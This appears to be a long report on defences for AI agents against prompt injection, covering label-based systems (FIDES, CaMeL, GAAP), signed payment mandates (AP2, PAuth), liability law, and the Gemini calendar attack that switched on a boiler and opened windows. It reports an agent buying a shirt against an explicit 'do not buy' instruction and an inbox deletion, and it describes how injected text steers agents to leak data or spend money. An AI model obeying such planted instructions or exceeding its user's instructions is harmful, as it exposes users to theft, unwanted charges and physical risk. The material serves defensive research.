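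AgentDojo's original attacks have also become less useful for testing new models. In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) left the benchmark out of their evaluation because frontier models resist its attacks even without a defense. *AutoDojo* (2026) replaces the fixed attacks with ones that adapt to each agent and defense, and these succeeded more often against many defenses that had looked strong. FIDES's guarantee does not depend on how an attacker words an instruction, so new wording alone should not defeat it, though an incorrect label or an incomplete policy still could.

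### How many approvals the labels save

Many real products ask for approval before every consequential action, so comparing FIDES with an unrestricted agent can overstate the burden of its checks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts how many approvals each kind of agent would need. It also introduces PRUDENTIA, a successor to FIDES whose planner can see the labels and policies. The planner has to explain why it needs to open a variable and which tools it plans to use afterward.

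The results with GPT-5 on AgentDojo were:

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Total approvals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, approval for every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic, with labels | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

PRUDENTIA completed about as many tasks without any approvals as the basic agent did with unlimited approvals. The totals are averages over five runs and include only completed tasks.

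The comparison assumes that people approve legitimate actions and stop malicious ones. That is optimistic, given how few developers in Anthropic's test refused a dangerous command. But people's failure to stop malicious actions also makes reducing the number of requests more valuable, since a person who sees seven requests is more likely to read them than one who sees 52.

FIDES and PRUDENTIA both use more computing than a basic agent. With GPT-4o, an average office task cost about 1.0 cent for the basic agent with labels, 1.7 cents for FIDES and 3.9 cents for PRUDENTIA. The extra cost comes from calls to the isolated model and from PRUDENTIA's planning. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce it.

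### CaMeL and newer systems

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, also separates planning from reading. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes how the original system works. The planning model receives only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. Ordinary software runs the program, and an isolated model extracts values from untrusted text when the program needs them. The software records where each value came from and who may read it, and a policy uses these records to allow or deny each tool call.

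CaMeL's planner writes its program before it sees any email, so an email can supply a date or a name but cannot make the planner add a step. FIDES is more flexible because its planner can open a variable and change its plan, but opening the variable taints what follows.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains why companies might want such checks in addition to a sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer. If the sandbox allows email, a manipulated agent can still send out private data in a message that looks normal. CaMeL can block that message based on where the data came from. However, some features of Python make it hard to prove in advance that a program will handle data correctly.

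*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP, a system built on the stricter assumption that the model, the user's prompt and all incoming data may be compromised. GAAP therefore tracks private data instead of using trust labels. It asks the user who may receive the data, for example whether a particular file may go to a particular email address, and stores the answer for later tasks.

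GAAP also keeps a log of past disclosures. If a user lets the agent upload a confidential file to a database, and a later task emails results from that database, GAAP checks whether the new recipient may see the file. FIDES tracks data only within a single task, so it would not connect the results to the file unless the database supplied the right label.

In the GAAP researchers' tests on AgentDojo using GPT-5, an unprotected agent completed 80.1% of the tasks, while GAAP and CaMeL each completed 64.6%. CaMeL reached 71.0% when it could rewrite a failed program up to ten times, but rerunning a program could repeat an action such as sending an email.

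In a separate set of 20 tasks, GAAP blocked every attempt to leak private data. One attack was meant to make the agent replace a phone number with the user's Social Security number. A second model that judged each action approved the disclosure, but GAAP tracked where the number came from and blocked the disclosure. GAAP required 39 interactions with the user across the 20 tasks. It protects only confidentiality, so a stranger could still get the agent to delete an email.

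PROVISO instead uses a model trained on examples to compare the agent's proposed action with an alternative, taking into account which information came from the user and which from outside. In the AgentDojo test, the alternative was a second attempt at the whole task. With Gemma 4 31B as the agent, attackers achieved their goals in 0.28% of attacked runs, and the agent completed 87.6% of tasks when there was no attack.

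These results are better in some respects than those of the stricter systems, but they come from a different model, and PROVISO offers no guarantee. Yan and colleagues trained it separately for each benchmark and did not test attacks designed to defeat it. The AgentDojo version also must try both sets of actions in a copy of the environment before choosing one. A developer would need a realistic copy of the user's mailbox, because a sent email cannot be taken back.

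### Who assigns the labels

Every system that relies on trust labels needs someone to decide which data to trust. Mail servers can often authenticate a sender's address, but a trusted colleague may still forward a stranger's message or paste part of it into a report.

Simple rules can also be too strict. In one AgentDojo task, the user wants a password reset link, and the mailbox contains messages from a genuine sender and a suspicious one. FIDES treated the text of every email as untrusted, so its planner could not determine which link to return. Costa and colleagues suggest that a planner with access to the labels could choose only links sent from trusted addresses.

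Reader lists raise similar problems. A reasonable list starts with the email's sender and recipients, but the sender may have shared the same information with many other people. The agent would then ask for approval to tell people what they already know.

A developer could use a classifier to check a document for prompt injection and relabel it as trusted if it passes. This would reduce the number of blocked actions, but any attack the classifier missed would also be labeled trusted. Costa and colleagues warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee.

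GAAP avoids trust labels but still needs descriptions of its tools. Without these descriptions, it might prompt the user to let the agent share everything on the computer with everyone the user can email. The researchers hope an open-source community will write and check the descriptions.

### Over-blocking and how to recover from it

Labels become stricter as an agent reads more, and they do not relax on their own. Kravchenko and colleagues designed APPA to give a blocked agent a way to continue.

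Their main method is to read untrusted data in a temporary branch of the agent's conversation. For example, a support agent can open a public bug report in a branch that can return only a ticket number, a severity level and the name of the affected component. The software then discards the branch, so the main conversation never contains the report's text. A malicious report could still supply the wrong severity level, so the developer has to decide whether to trust it.

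APPA also checks calls to tools that both read and send data before they run. In one test, a tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it to someone outside the company. A check that considers only what the agent has already read would approve the call. APPA calculates the label that the data will have after the tool reads it, and blocks the email.

Kravchenko and colleagues compared APPA with two configurations of FIDES on 20 office workflows, using three recent models. APPA completed 87–91% of the tasks and no attacks succeeded. The FIDES configurations completed 36–46%, and attacks succeeded in 26–35% of runs.

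However, the researchers wrote both the workflows and the FIDES policies. Unlike APPA's policies, the FIDES policies did not specify details such as the exact permitted recipient or which approvals had to come first. The result is therefore better evidence that detailed policies matter than that one system is better. There is stronger evidence that APPA's temporary branches help, because APPA completed only 56.5% of the tasks when the researchers removed them in a test with GPT-5.6 Luna.

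### When the email has to decide the action

Some requests require the agent to follow instructions from an email. For example, a user may ask it to complete a to-do list that a colleague sent. Neither the user nor the planner can specify the actions without reading the list.

Kolluri and colleagues let the user endorse the email by confirming that its contents are trustworthy. PRUDENTIA then treats it as trusted data. If the email lists ten tasks that each need a sensitive tool, the user makes one decision instead of approving ten actions. If the agent only needs to report the email's contents, it can read them without endorsement because no sensitive action will follow.

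If the user endorses an email but overlooks a malicious instruction in it, the agent may carry out that instruction with no further approval. Approving each action takes longer, but the user sees what the agent is about to do. Endorsement therefore makes more sense for a short list from a known colleague than for a long document from an unfamiliar sender.

CaMeL cannot handle this kind of task in its original form, because its planner has to write the whole program before reading the list. GAAP can, if the user allows it to share the list with the model, but it does not check whether the instructions on the list are legitimate. *AutoDojo* reports that attacks succeeded much more often when the user left actions or details to outside content, which is further evidence that these tasks are risky.

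Labels cannot ensure that an agent makes sensible decisions. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions from the planner, which changed the password because one amount was high. This counted as a success on the benchmark and broke no policy, but the planner had not looked at the relevant evidence. Labels offer just as little protection when an agent misuses its access without an attacker, as in the February 2026 inbox deletion.

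### FIDES in Microsoft's products

Microsoft's Agent Framework, a set of tools for building agents, includes FIDES as a feature that Microsoft describes as experimental. FIDES works only in Python, and developers have to turn it on. By default, it hides untrusted results from the main model and blocks calls that violate a policy. Developers can instead require approval for those calls, or run FIDES without blocking anything to see which calls it would have stopped.

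The framework uses simpler labels than the research system. Its documentation describes three levels of confidentiality: public, private, and user identity, which covers data such as credentials. These levels cannot express that Alex and Priya may read a message but Marco may not. The documented settings also apply to a whole tool, so a developer cannot use them to require a trusted recipient while allowing an untrusted body.

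If a developer forgets to label a tool's output, the framework treats it as untrusted and public. Treating it as untrusted is cautious, but treating it as public means the confidentiality check would let the agent publish data from a tool that reads private files. Developers therefore need to label their private data sources, even if they rely on the defaults for everything else.

Microsoft acknowledges other limitations. One untrusted message can restrict the rest of a run, and approval requests do not yet show the user all the relevant label information. The isolated model can answer only one request at a time and cannot hold a longer conversation.

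Microsoft has also worked with GitHub to add labels to GitHub's MCP server and experimental checks to Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a command window. The server labels content from public repositories as untrusted and content from private ones as trusted. This can prevent a stranger's public bug report from causing a leak of private code, but it doesn't protect against a malicious instruction someone has copied into a private repository.

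Copilot CLI's checks cover only some of the tools on GitHub's server and none on other MCP servers. For those servers, Microsoft has released an experimental gateway that adds labels and policies, including for some of Microsoft's own email tools. Microsoft plans to propose a common label format to the MCP community. Until servers adopt one, developers have to write the labeling rules and policies for most email tools themselves.

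## Limiting an agent's authority to a single purchase

An order has only a few important details, and a user can specify most of them exactly, so an agent's authority to buy something can be much narrower than its authority to write an email. If the user names the product, the shop and the maximum price, software can check the order against each of them before payment.

A purchase is also one of the clearest cases under NVIDIA's two-part test. The agent needs the user's card or shop account and spends the user's money, so there is no doubt that the action is sensitive, as there is with reading an inbox. Untrusted data is also hard to avoid, because shopping almost always involves reading text from sellers, advertisers and reviewers.

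### What untrusted data can change in an order

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a particular pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. Text from strangers could change any part of the order.

| Part of the order | What untrusted data could do | A limit the user could set |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Steer the agent to a different model or a counterfeit | One product code, or a short list |
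| Seller | Send the agent to an unfamiliar shop | Named shops |
| Price | Persuade the agent to accept a higher price or paid extras | A maximum total, including delivery |
| Quantity | Make the agent order several pairs | One pair |
| Delivery address | Send the shoes to someone else | The address in the user's account |
| Payee | Redirect the money to another account | The shop's own account |

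The user can usually return the wrong shoes, but may never recover money sent to a stranger's bank account.

A spending cap prevents only some of these problems. Sharma and colleagues point out that a limit of $500 per transaction does not entitle an agent to pay $499 when its user said to pay $100. The cap applies to all tasks, whereas the instruction gives permission for one. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and PAuth, which Sharma and colleagues designed, are both meant to express that narrower permission in a form that shops and banks can check.

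### Signed mandates in AP2

Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that creates open standards. In April 2026, the alliance announced work on standards for purchases by agents, starting from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent system (FIDO Alliance, 2026).

AP2 uses mandates, which are cryptographically signed digital permissions. The signature identifies the key that approved the mandate and reveals any later change. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A Payment Mandate covers what the agent may pay and goes to the companies that handle the payment.

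When the user is present, AP2's *Flow Examples* describes a purchase that works roughly as follows:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a checkout that lists the items and prices.
2. The agent prepares both mandates and sends them to a "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary software controls without a language model.
3. The user reviews the purchase on that screen and approves it, for example with a fingerprint. The trusted surface then signs both mandates.
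4. The credential provider, which supplies the means of payment, checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token.
5. The merchant compares the Checkout Mandate with the current cart and starts the payment. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout.
6. The merchant and the payment processor send back signed receipts.

Both mandates contain a hash of the checkout, a short code that changes if anyone alters the items or the price. If a malicious web page leads the agent to swap the shoes after the user has approved them, the hash no longer matches and the merchant rejects the order. If the swap happens before approval, the user has to notice it on the screen.

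### When the user is absent

A user who wants the agent to wait for a lower price can't approve a finished cart. Version 0.2 of AP2 therefore lets the user sign "open" mandates, which set limits on a future purchase. These mandates contain the agent's public key, so another program cannot use them. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs the "closed" mandates for that purchase with its own key. The merchant and the credential provider then check that the purchase is within the user's limits.

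| Document | Who signs when the user is present | Who signs when the user is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout with items and prices | Merchant | Merchant |
| Open mandates with limits | Not needed | User, through the trusted surface |
| Closed mandates for one purchase | User, through the trusted surface | Agent |
| Receipts | Merchant and payment processor | Merchant and payment processor |

AP2 also allows the company that provides the agent to sign in the user's place, if the other parties trust it.

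AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists the limits a user can set, which cover the merchant, the payee, the means of payment, the amount, the payment date, and the exact items and quantities. In one example, the user accepts either red or blue shoes but wants only one pair, so a checkout with both pairs fails.

No built-in limit covers the delivery address, although developers can add new kinds of limit. Item limits also depend on product codes, so they work better for a particular shoe than for a request like "two tickets close to the main stage". A merchant that is unsure whether it can meet the request can bring the user back to confirm the purchase.

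AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. It also forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate until the merchant or payment company has rejected the previous attempt, because otherwise the agent could buy the same shoes from two shops. A compromised agent could ignore that rule unless the credential provider also tracks the mandates it has accepted.

Signatures do not protect which product the agent chooses within the limits. *Poisoned Mandates*, a poster by Bhorpe, Bhujang and Behera at the DEF CON security conference, reports that neither AP2 nor two competing protocols treat a merchant's product description as text that an attacker could control. A malicious description could therefore influence which permitted item the agent buys.

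### Purchases the user never wanted

In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The shop records the order, the agent's provider records the instruction not to buy, and the payment service records the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task.

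AP2 could prevent this purchase at a shop that requires mandates, because the user never approved a mandate. However, if the agent's provider signs on the user's behalf, the shop has to trust that the provider obtained the user's consent. Luitel suggests that providers turn each request into limits that other companies can enforce, such as "search for 15 minutes" and "no purchase", and show these limits to the user before the agent starts.

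A signed mandate can stop a purchase that exceeds the user's limits, but it is less useful when the purchase is within those limits and still wrong. *The Agent With Your Credit Card* (tianpan.co, 2026) gives the example of an agent with a $400 limit that buys a $380 flight to Denver International Airport when the user meant a regional airport.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* claims only that its records can be evidence of "what the user, and each role saw", and it leaves the procedure for resolving disputes to others. The protocol's documentation likewise describes the records as evidence to help payment networks decide who is liable. Luitel's criticism therefore concerns a problem that AP2 does not claim to solve.

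Google has answered part of the criticism. A Google Cloud summary of a discussion about an earlier version of AP2 considers a user who wants teal shoes but approves a purchase of blue ones. The user signed a record showing the blue shoes, so the user is responsible. This answer is reasonable if the user saw the exact product and had time to look at it, but weaker if the user was absent and had approved a set of limits without seeing the shoes.

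The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, addresses some of the missing evidence. It would generally require agents that act for users under a documented and revocable permission to keep real-time records. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user delegated authority. Luitel notes that the bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence across all the companies involved in a purchase.

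### How PAuth checks an order

In AP2, the shopping agent interprets the user's request and drafts the mandates, so the user has to check that they are right. PAuth leaves the interpretation to the shop and the bank, which work from the user's signed request.

To do this, the bank's language model translates the request into a short program. The model has no access to web pages or emails, so a stranger's text cannot influence the translation. Ordinary software then extracts what Sharma and colleagues call an "NL (natural language) slice" for each of the bank's tools. A slice describes the expected call to the tool and the conditions that must hold before it. It can include values not yet known, such as "the total of the cart".

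Each service returns its results in signed envelopes, so the bank can check where the results came from. The agent passes the envelopes between services but cannot change them without invalidating the signatures.

One of the researchers' test tasks asks the agent to find the cheapest item under $80, buy one and pay the shop's bank account, or do nothing if no item is cheap enough. Suppose the shop sells items for $35, $60 and $95. The order then proceeds as follows:

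1. The shop and the bank receive the signed request and derive their slices.
2. The agent asks for the product list, which the shop returns in a signed envelope.
3. The agent adds the $35 item to the cart, and the shop signs a confirmation.
4. The agent asks for the cart total, and the shop returns a signed value of $35.
5. The agent asks the bank to send $35 to the account in the user's request.
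6. The bank checks the signatures and the price condition, confirms that the item is in the cart, and compares the payment with the signed total. Everything matches, so it sends the money.

If the agent tried to pay $36, use another account, or skip the cart, the bank would ask the user about that specific payment. The shop has its own slice for adding items, so it would also question an attempt to add the $60 item. The user does not have to approve the $35 payment, even though that amount never appeared in the request.

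The example also shows that the protection depends on how the user's request is translated into checks. The request begins, "I don't want to spend more than $80", but the checks that Sharma and colleagues describe compare only the item's price with that limit. If delivery added $50 to the price of a $35 item, the bank might approve a payment of $85. A different translation could apply the limit to the total and stop the payment. To avoid such misreadings, the researchers suggest that the agent first restate its interpretation for the user to confirm.

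### AuthBench

The tasks and unwanted operations in the PAuth test come from AuthBench, a benchmark that adds shopping tasks to the four environments in AgentDojo. Sharma and colleagues created the unwanted operations, or adversarial calls, by running each task normally and then making calls that changed an important value, used an unrelated tool or tried to skip a condition. This tests the authorization check directly, without relying on an attack that deceives a particular model.

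| Wording of the tasks | Ordinary tasks completed without asking the user | Adversarial calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71 of 100 | 634 of 634 |
| Rewritten with all necessary details | 100 of 100 | 634 of 634 |

"Blocked" means PAuth asked the user for permission. The results were the same on OpenClaw, a separate agent system in which the services exchanged signed envelopes over a network.

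The perfect score for ordinary tasks depends on their rewritten wording. One original task was to update the rent payment, and the new version specified an amount of $1,200. The other original tasks that led to a question were also vague or involved following instructions in a file. Many everyday requests are closer to the original wording, so users would probably see more questions than the perfect score suggests.

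Only five of the 100 tasks involved shopping, but they accounted for 104 of the adversarial calls. The researchers acknowledge that the tasks favored PAuth because most were clear and self-contained, and all the necessary tools were available. GPT-4.1 translated the tasks in the main runs, and three other models also made no mistakes on the subsets used to test them.

The researchers expect most translation errors to cause unnecessary questions, because PAuth blocks any call that does not match a slice. A random error is unlikely to permit an attacker's exact payment. But an error in translating the user's limit, as in the delivery example, could permit a payment the user did not want.

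PAuth also relies on each service to report its own data accurately. The bank can verify that the shop reported a total of $35, but not that the product is genuine or that the shop described it honestly. PAuth does not lock the price during the purchase. Each service must also pay for its own translation, which cost between 0.2 and 3.8 cents per task on average, depending on the model and the type of task.

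### ActGov and the source of the purchase target

AP2 and PAuth both need shops and payment companies to cooperate. A developer can instead check where a purchase decision came from before the agent contacts the shop. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes this check between the agent and its tools.

ActGov turns each proposed tool call and its context into a fixed set of facts, then applies rules to them to allow the call, block it or refer it for approval. One of the facts is whether the purchase target came from "clean platform context", which presumably means that the agent found the product in the shop's own data and was not following a planted instruction to buy it.

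This fact is one of several inputs to the rules that describe how an action's target relates to the user's task. Other facts record whether a value came from the user, a trusted document, injected content or the model itself. Rules can then block a target whose origin is unsuitable for its role. For example, a payee's account number may need a more reliable source than the text of a message.

A language model classifies the origin of each value, and it can still misclassify some. Before deployment, a program called a solver searches for cases where the rules would violate a stated safety requirement. This search can find gaps in the rules but not errors in the model's classifications.

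Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a newer benchmark in which legitimate tasks often depend on instructions from outside sources. With ActGov, no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo. On AgentDyn, attacks succeeded in at most 0.7% of runs, compared with 3.6–11.1% without a defense. Both tests used all the rules together, so they did not measure the effect of the purchase check alone.

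When there was no attack, ActGov reduced the share of AgentDyn tasks that DeepSeek-v4-pro completed from 76.7% to 60.0%, while Qwen3.6-flash completed 66.7% with or without it. The rules also worked poorly in environments they weren't developed for. With rules developed on AgentDojo, DeepSeek-v4-pro completed only 10.0% of the AgentDyn tasks. A developer of a shopping agent would therefore need rules for the particular shops and tools the agent uses.

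### Who bears the loss in the United States

These checks don't determine who pays if a purchase goes wrong. For debit cards and other electronic transfers from US consumer accounts, that depends largely on whether the transfer is "unauthorized" under Regulation E. The federal government's online edition of its regulations (the eCFR) defines an unauthorized transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiates without actual authority and from which the consumer receives no benefit.

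The definition of an unauthorized transfer excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave the means to access the account, until the consumer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. This exclusion matters because eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* limits the consumer's losses only when a transfer is unauthorized. For a lost or stolen card, the limit is generally $50 if the consumer reports it within two business days of learning about the loss.

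The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* (2016), lists debit cards, personal identification numbers and other means of initiating a transfer among the means of access. A password or payment token that a user gives to an agent would probably qualify. Under the commentary, if a consumer lends a card to a relative or coworker who spends more than the consumer allowed, the consumer is fully liable until the bank receives notice.

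This reasoning would make users responsible when their AI agents overreach. But the rule concerns a "person", which Regulation E defines as a human being or an organization. An AI model is neither, although the company that operates it is an organization. A bank could also argue that the consumer initiated the transfer using software, and so cannot claim that someone else made an unauthorized transfer.

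Prompt injection makes the question harder. The commentary treats a transfer as unauthorized if a thief obtained the card or password from the consumer through fraud. But an attacker who manipulates an agent may never obtain either, because the agent uses the credential itself. It is unclear whether the law should treat this as theft or as a mistake by someone the consumer trusted.

Regulation Z limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50. However, use counts as authorized if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. A merchant could argue that an agent with a working card and access to the user's account had at least apparent authority.

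### The EU rule on amount and payee

EU law comes closer to tying authorization to a specific payment. Article 97 of the second Payment Services Directive requires strong authentication for remote electronic payments to be linked to a specific amount and payee. Under Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389, the payer must be able to see both, and the authentication code must be valid only for that amount and payee. The regulation exempts some payments, including many small ones.

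If a user authenticates a payment of €80 to a shoe shop, an agent cannot use the authentication code to pay €90 or to pay someone else. But the rule doesn't cover the product, quantity or delivery address, so the agent could still order the wrong shoes for €80 or have them sent to a stranger. AP2's Checkout Mandate covers more of the order because it includes the merchant's signed list of items.

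The rule is also harder to apply when the user is absent. The user's open mandate may allow a purchase of up to €100, but the exact price is unknown until the agent finds an offer. A signed price limit cannot simply replace an authentication code for a specific amount, so payment companies need another legal basis for the purchase, such as an exemption.

Payment companies in the EU generally have to refund payments that the customer did not authorize. Under Article 72 of the directive, a company's record that someone used the customer's card or account is not necessarily enough to prove authorization. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, suggests that customers may seek refunds by saying an agent paid without their authorization. A signed mandate would be better evidence than a login record, but a court might still have to decide whether the purchase matched the user's instructions.

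### Banks and regulators in late 2026

Some US banks have tried to settle who is liable for agents' actions through their contracts. In November 2026, Wells Fargo told customers that they were responsible for what their agents did with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). By early December, California was examining whether major banks were unfairly making customers bear losses caused by AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

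Some companies have accepted part of the risk voluntarily. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reported in November that American Express was the only credit card provider offering protection against incorrect purchases by AI. Stripe also provides coverage for Meta's Muse. These commitments can help a customer get a refund, but they don't establish what the law requires of other companies.

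Banks also often lack the evidence to judge a dispute, because they may see what an agent spent but not what the user authorized. Panelists discussed this problem at a banking conference, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Mandates could supply some of that evidence if merchants and banks adopt them. Meanwhile, major banks are moving to keep agents out of customer accounts, and lawyers interviewed for Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* said the growing use of agents could lead to litigation over how existing consumer protection laws apply.

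## How calendar invitations made Gemini control home devices

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) put instructions for Google's Gemini assistant in the titles of calendar invitations. Gemini then switched on a boiler, turned on lights and opened windows in a test apartment. A bank can check a payment's amount and payee before it releases the money, but a command to a connected boiler or window contains neither and may only need to come from the right account.

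The researchers used only their own accounts and devices and reported the problem to Google in February 2025. They recorded the attacks on video but published no success rates, so the study shows that the attacks could work on a widely used product but not how reliably.

### From the invitation to the boiler

Gemini used a central model, the orchestrator, which called on specialized agents for services such as Google Calendar and Google Home. The attack took this path:

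1. The attacker sends the user an invitation with instructions in its title.
2. The user asks Gemini about upcoming events.
3. The calendar agent reads the events and passes its output, including the attacker's title, to the orchestrator.
4. Gemini answers the question, and nothing happens in the apartment.
5. The user thanks Gemini. The orchestrator calls the Google Home agent, which switches on the boiler.

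The calendar is the source and the Google Home tool is the sink. Google had put two barriers between them. Only the orchestrator could start another agent, and each agent kept its working context private. But the orchestrator still received each agent's output, and the attacker's text reached it that way. Isolating agents from each other gives little protection if they can still pass on free text that a stranger wrote.

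The attacker needed the user's email address and a way to get the invitation into the calendar. Users can set Google Calendar to add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they respond. The stricter settings would stop many strangers, but Nassi and colleagues point out that the attacker may be a spouse, a boss or a former friend. Such a person may count as a known sender and may know where the user lives.

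### Why the taint mark must outlast the request

Gemini turned on the boiler one turn after it read the invitation, when the user said "thank you." If the software around the model marks the run as tainted when Gemini reads the calendar and then clears the mark once Gemini has answered, the boiler call appears to follow from trusted input. But the attacker's invitation title is still in the conversation, and the model reads it again before choosing its next action.

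The mark must therefore last as long as the untrusted text, or anything derived from it, stays in the model's context. A system that tracks data within a single task, as FIDES does, must carefully define where a task ends. If every user message starts a new task and clears the labels, the system won't block the delayed action.

Nassi and colleagues recommend limiting how many agents can run in response to one message. This limit has the same weakness, because a delayed action happens in response to the next message, when the count has restarted. Their proposed rule against starting other agents after a tool has read outside data would work better, as long as it also applies in later turns.

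A longer-lasting mark also leads to more approval requests, even to control the kitchen lights. A developer could avoid the extra requests by removing the calendar text from the conversation once Gemini has answered. Ordinary software could also recognize a direct command that names the device and the setting, and carry it out without using the tainted conversation.

The software also has to save the mark with anything that enters long-term memory, because a researcher had already shown that injected instructions could add false entries to Gemini's memory.

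### How the researchers scored the risk

Nassi and colleagues adapted their method from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. They gave each attack one score for impact and another for likelihood, then looked up the combination in a table.

The impact score covers financial, operational, safety and privacy harm. Each has five grades, from negligible to critical, and the highest grade becomes the attack's impact. The researchers graded the home devices as follows:

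| Type of harm | Boiler or lights | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | Minor | Negligible |
| Operational | Minor | Minor |
| Safety | Moderate | Severe |
| Privacy | Negligible | Critical |
| Overall impact | Moderate | Critical |

Opening the windows gets a safety grade of severe because a burglar could climb in. The overall grade is critical because of the privacy risk that someone could photograph the user through the open window.

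The likelihood score is the average of six factors, each worth 0 to 3 points, with more points for an easier attack. For the windows, the paper's description gives these values:

| Factor | Without the proposed defenses | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 (a laptop or phone) | 1 (a cluster of graphics processors) |
| Expertise | 2 (a computer science graduate) | 1 (an AI expert) |
| Window of opportunity | 3 (any time) | 3 |
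| Knowledge needed | 2 (the user's email address) | 0 (details of the defenses) |
| Preparation time | 3 (less than a day) | 0 (several months) |
| User interaction | 2 (a common request) | 2 |
| Average | 15 / 6 = 2.5 | 7 / 6 ≈ 1.17 |

An average of at least 2.4 counts as "very likely", and one from 0.6 up to 1.2 as "unlikely". The last step combines likelihood with impact:

| Likelihood | Negligible impact | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Critical |
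|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely (2.4–3.0) | Low | Medium | High | Very high | Critical |
| Likely (1.8–2.4) | Low | Medium | High | High | Very high |
| Moderately likely (1.2–1.8) | Very low | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely (0.6–1.2) | Very low | Very low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Very unlikely (below 0.6) | Very low | Very low | Very low | Low | Low |

The defenses therefore lower the risk of opening the windows from critical to medium, and the risk of controlling the boiler or the lights from high to low.

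The full set of 14 scenarios covers much more than home devices:

| Scenarios | Original risk | Risk with defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming video of the user, opening windows, stealing emails, spreading a worm | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing meeting details, phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Offensive messages, boiler, lights, finding the user's location | High | Low |
| Spam, deleting calendar events, downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
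| Disinformation | Low | Very low |

Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of the threats were rated high or above, but the figure from their list is 71% (10 of 14). Their disinformation scenario relies on the earlier memory research. They describe the worm, which would spread through a victim's email contacts, as an extension of the email theft.

### What the scores leave out

In this method, "very likely" means that an attack is easy to carry out, not that it is common. None of the six factors measures how many people own connected windows or how many attackers want to open them. The ratings are useful for deciding which attack to prevent first, but they don't measure a household's chance of a break-in.

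Averaging can also hide a serious obstacle. An attack that required Google's secret source code would score 0 for knowledge, but if it were as easy as possible in every other respect, it would average 15 / 6 = 2.5. The calendar attack, which requires only an email address, has the same average.

The ratings with defenses are the researchers' estimates of how hard it would be to get past several protections at once. They did not build the protections and attack them. The medium risk rating for the windows is also borderline, because one more point on any factor would raise the average to 1.33 and the risk to high.

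### One tool, many levels of severity

Under NVIDIA's two-part test, the whole Google Home tool is sensitive, whether it controls a lamp or a window. A developer who requires approval for every use of the tool will annoy people who want to turn on a light, but without any approval step, a stranger could open their windows.

How much harm a call can do depends partly on the device and the setting, which are inputs to the tool. Closing a window is usually harmless, even when opening it would not be. Turning off the heating in January can do more harm than setting the thermostat to 20 degrees. The circumstances also matter. An open window is more dangerous on the ground floor of an empty house than on the tenth floor with someone at home. A policy can check the device and the setting at every call, but the assistant may not know which floor the window is on.

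Nassi and colleagues gave all three home attacks a minor operational grade because a single command reverses each of them. The user can close the window but can't undo a burglary or take back a photograph. The risk depends on how much harm can happen before someone notices, and a user who is away may not notice for hours or days.

This limits the value of an undo button, which the researchers recommend along with a notification after each action. Undoing works well for lights, but for a window it helps only if the user sees the notification in time. The researchers suggest a countdown with a cancel button only as a last resort, because it relies on the user to stop the attack.

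### What Google lets Gemini control

Google had already drawn some of these distinctions when it connected Gemini to home devices in 2024, before the study. It excluded some actions on gates, cameras, locks, doors and garage doors, according to Willison (2024), in *Control your smart home devices with the Gemini mobile app on Android*. Google also warned users that the controls were for convenience only. Willison predicted that security researchers would soon try to exploit the feature.

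Windows were not among the examples, though a burglar can use an open window much like an open door. A list of device types can therefore omit a device that creates the same danger. A rule against any action that gives access to the home would have covered both doors and windows.

According to Google's April 2026 help page, the Gemini app still could not unlock doors or perform any action on a security device that needs a PIN. The page listed lights, thermostats, heaters, curtains, blinds and appliances among the devices Gemini could control. Google also told users not to rely on Gemini where a failure to start or stop something could cause injury.

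Some of the rules let software make a home more secure but not less. 9to5Google's coverage of Gemini for Home, the version for smart speakers and displays, includes locking the front door as an example command. Starting in January 2026, Google Home automations could arm a security system but not disarm it, according to Google's release notes (2026). These are sensible defaults, although locking a door can still shut someone out.

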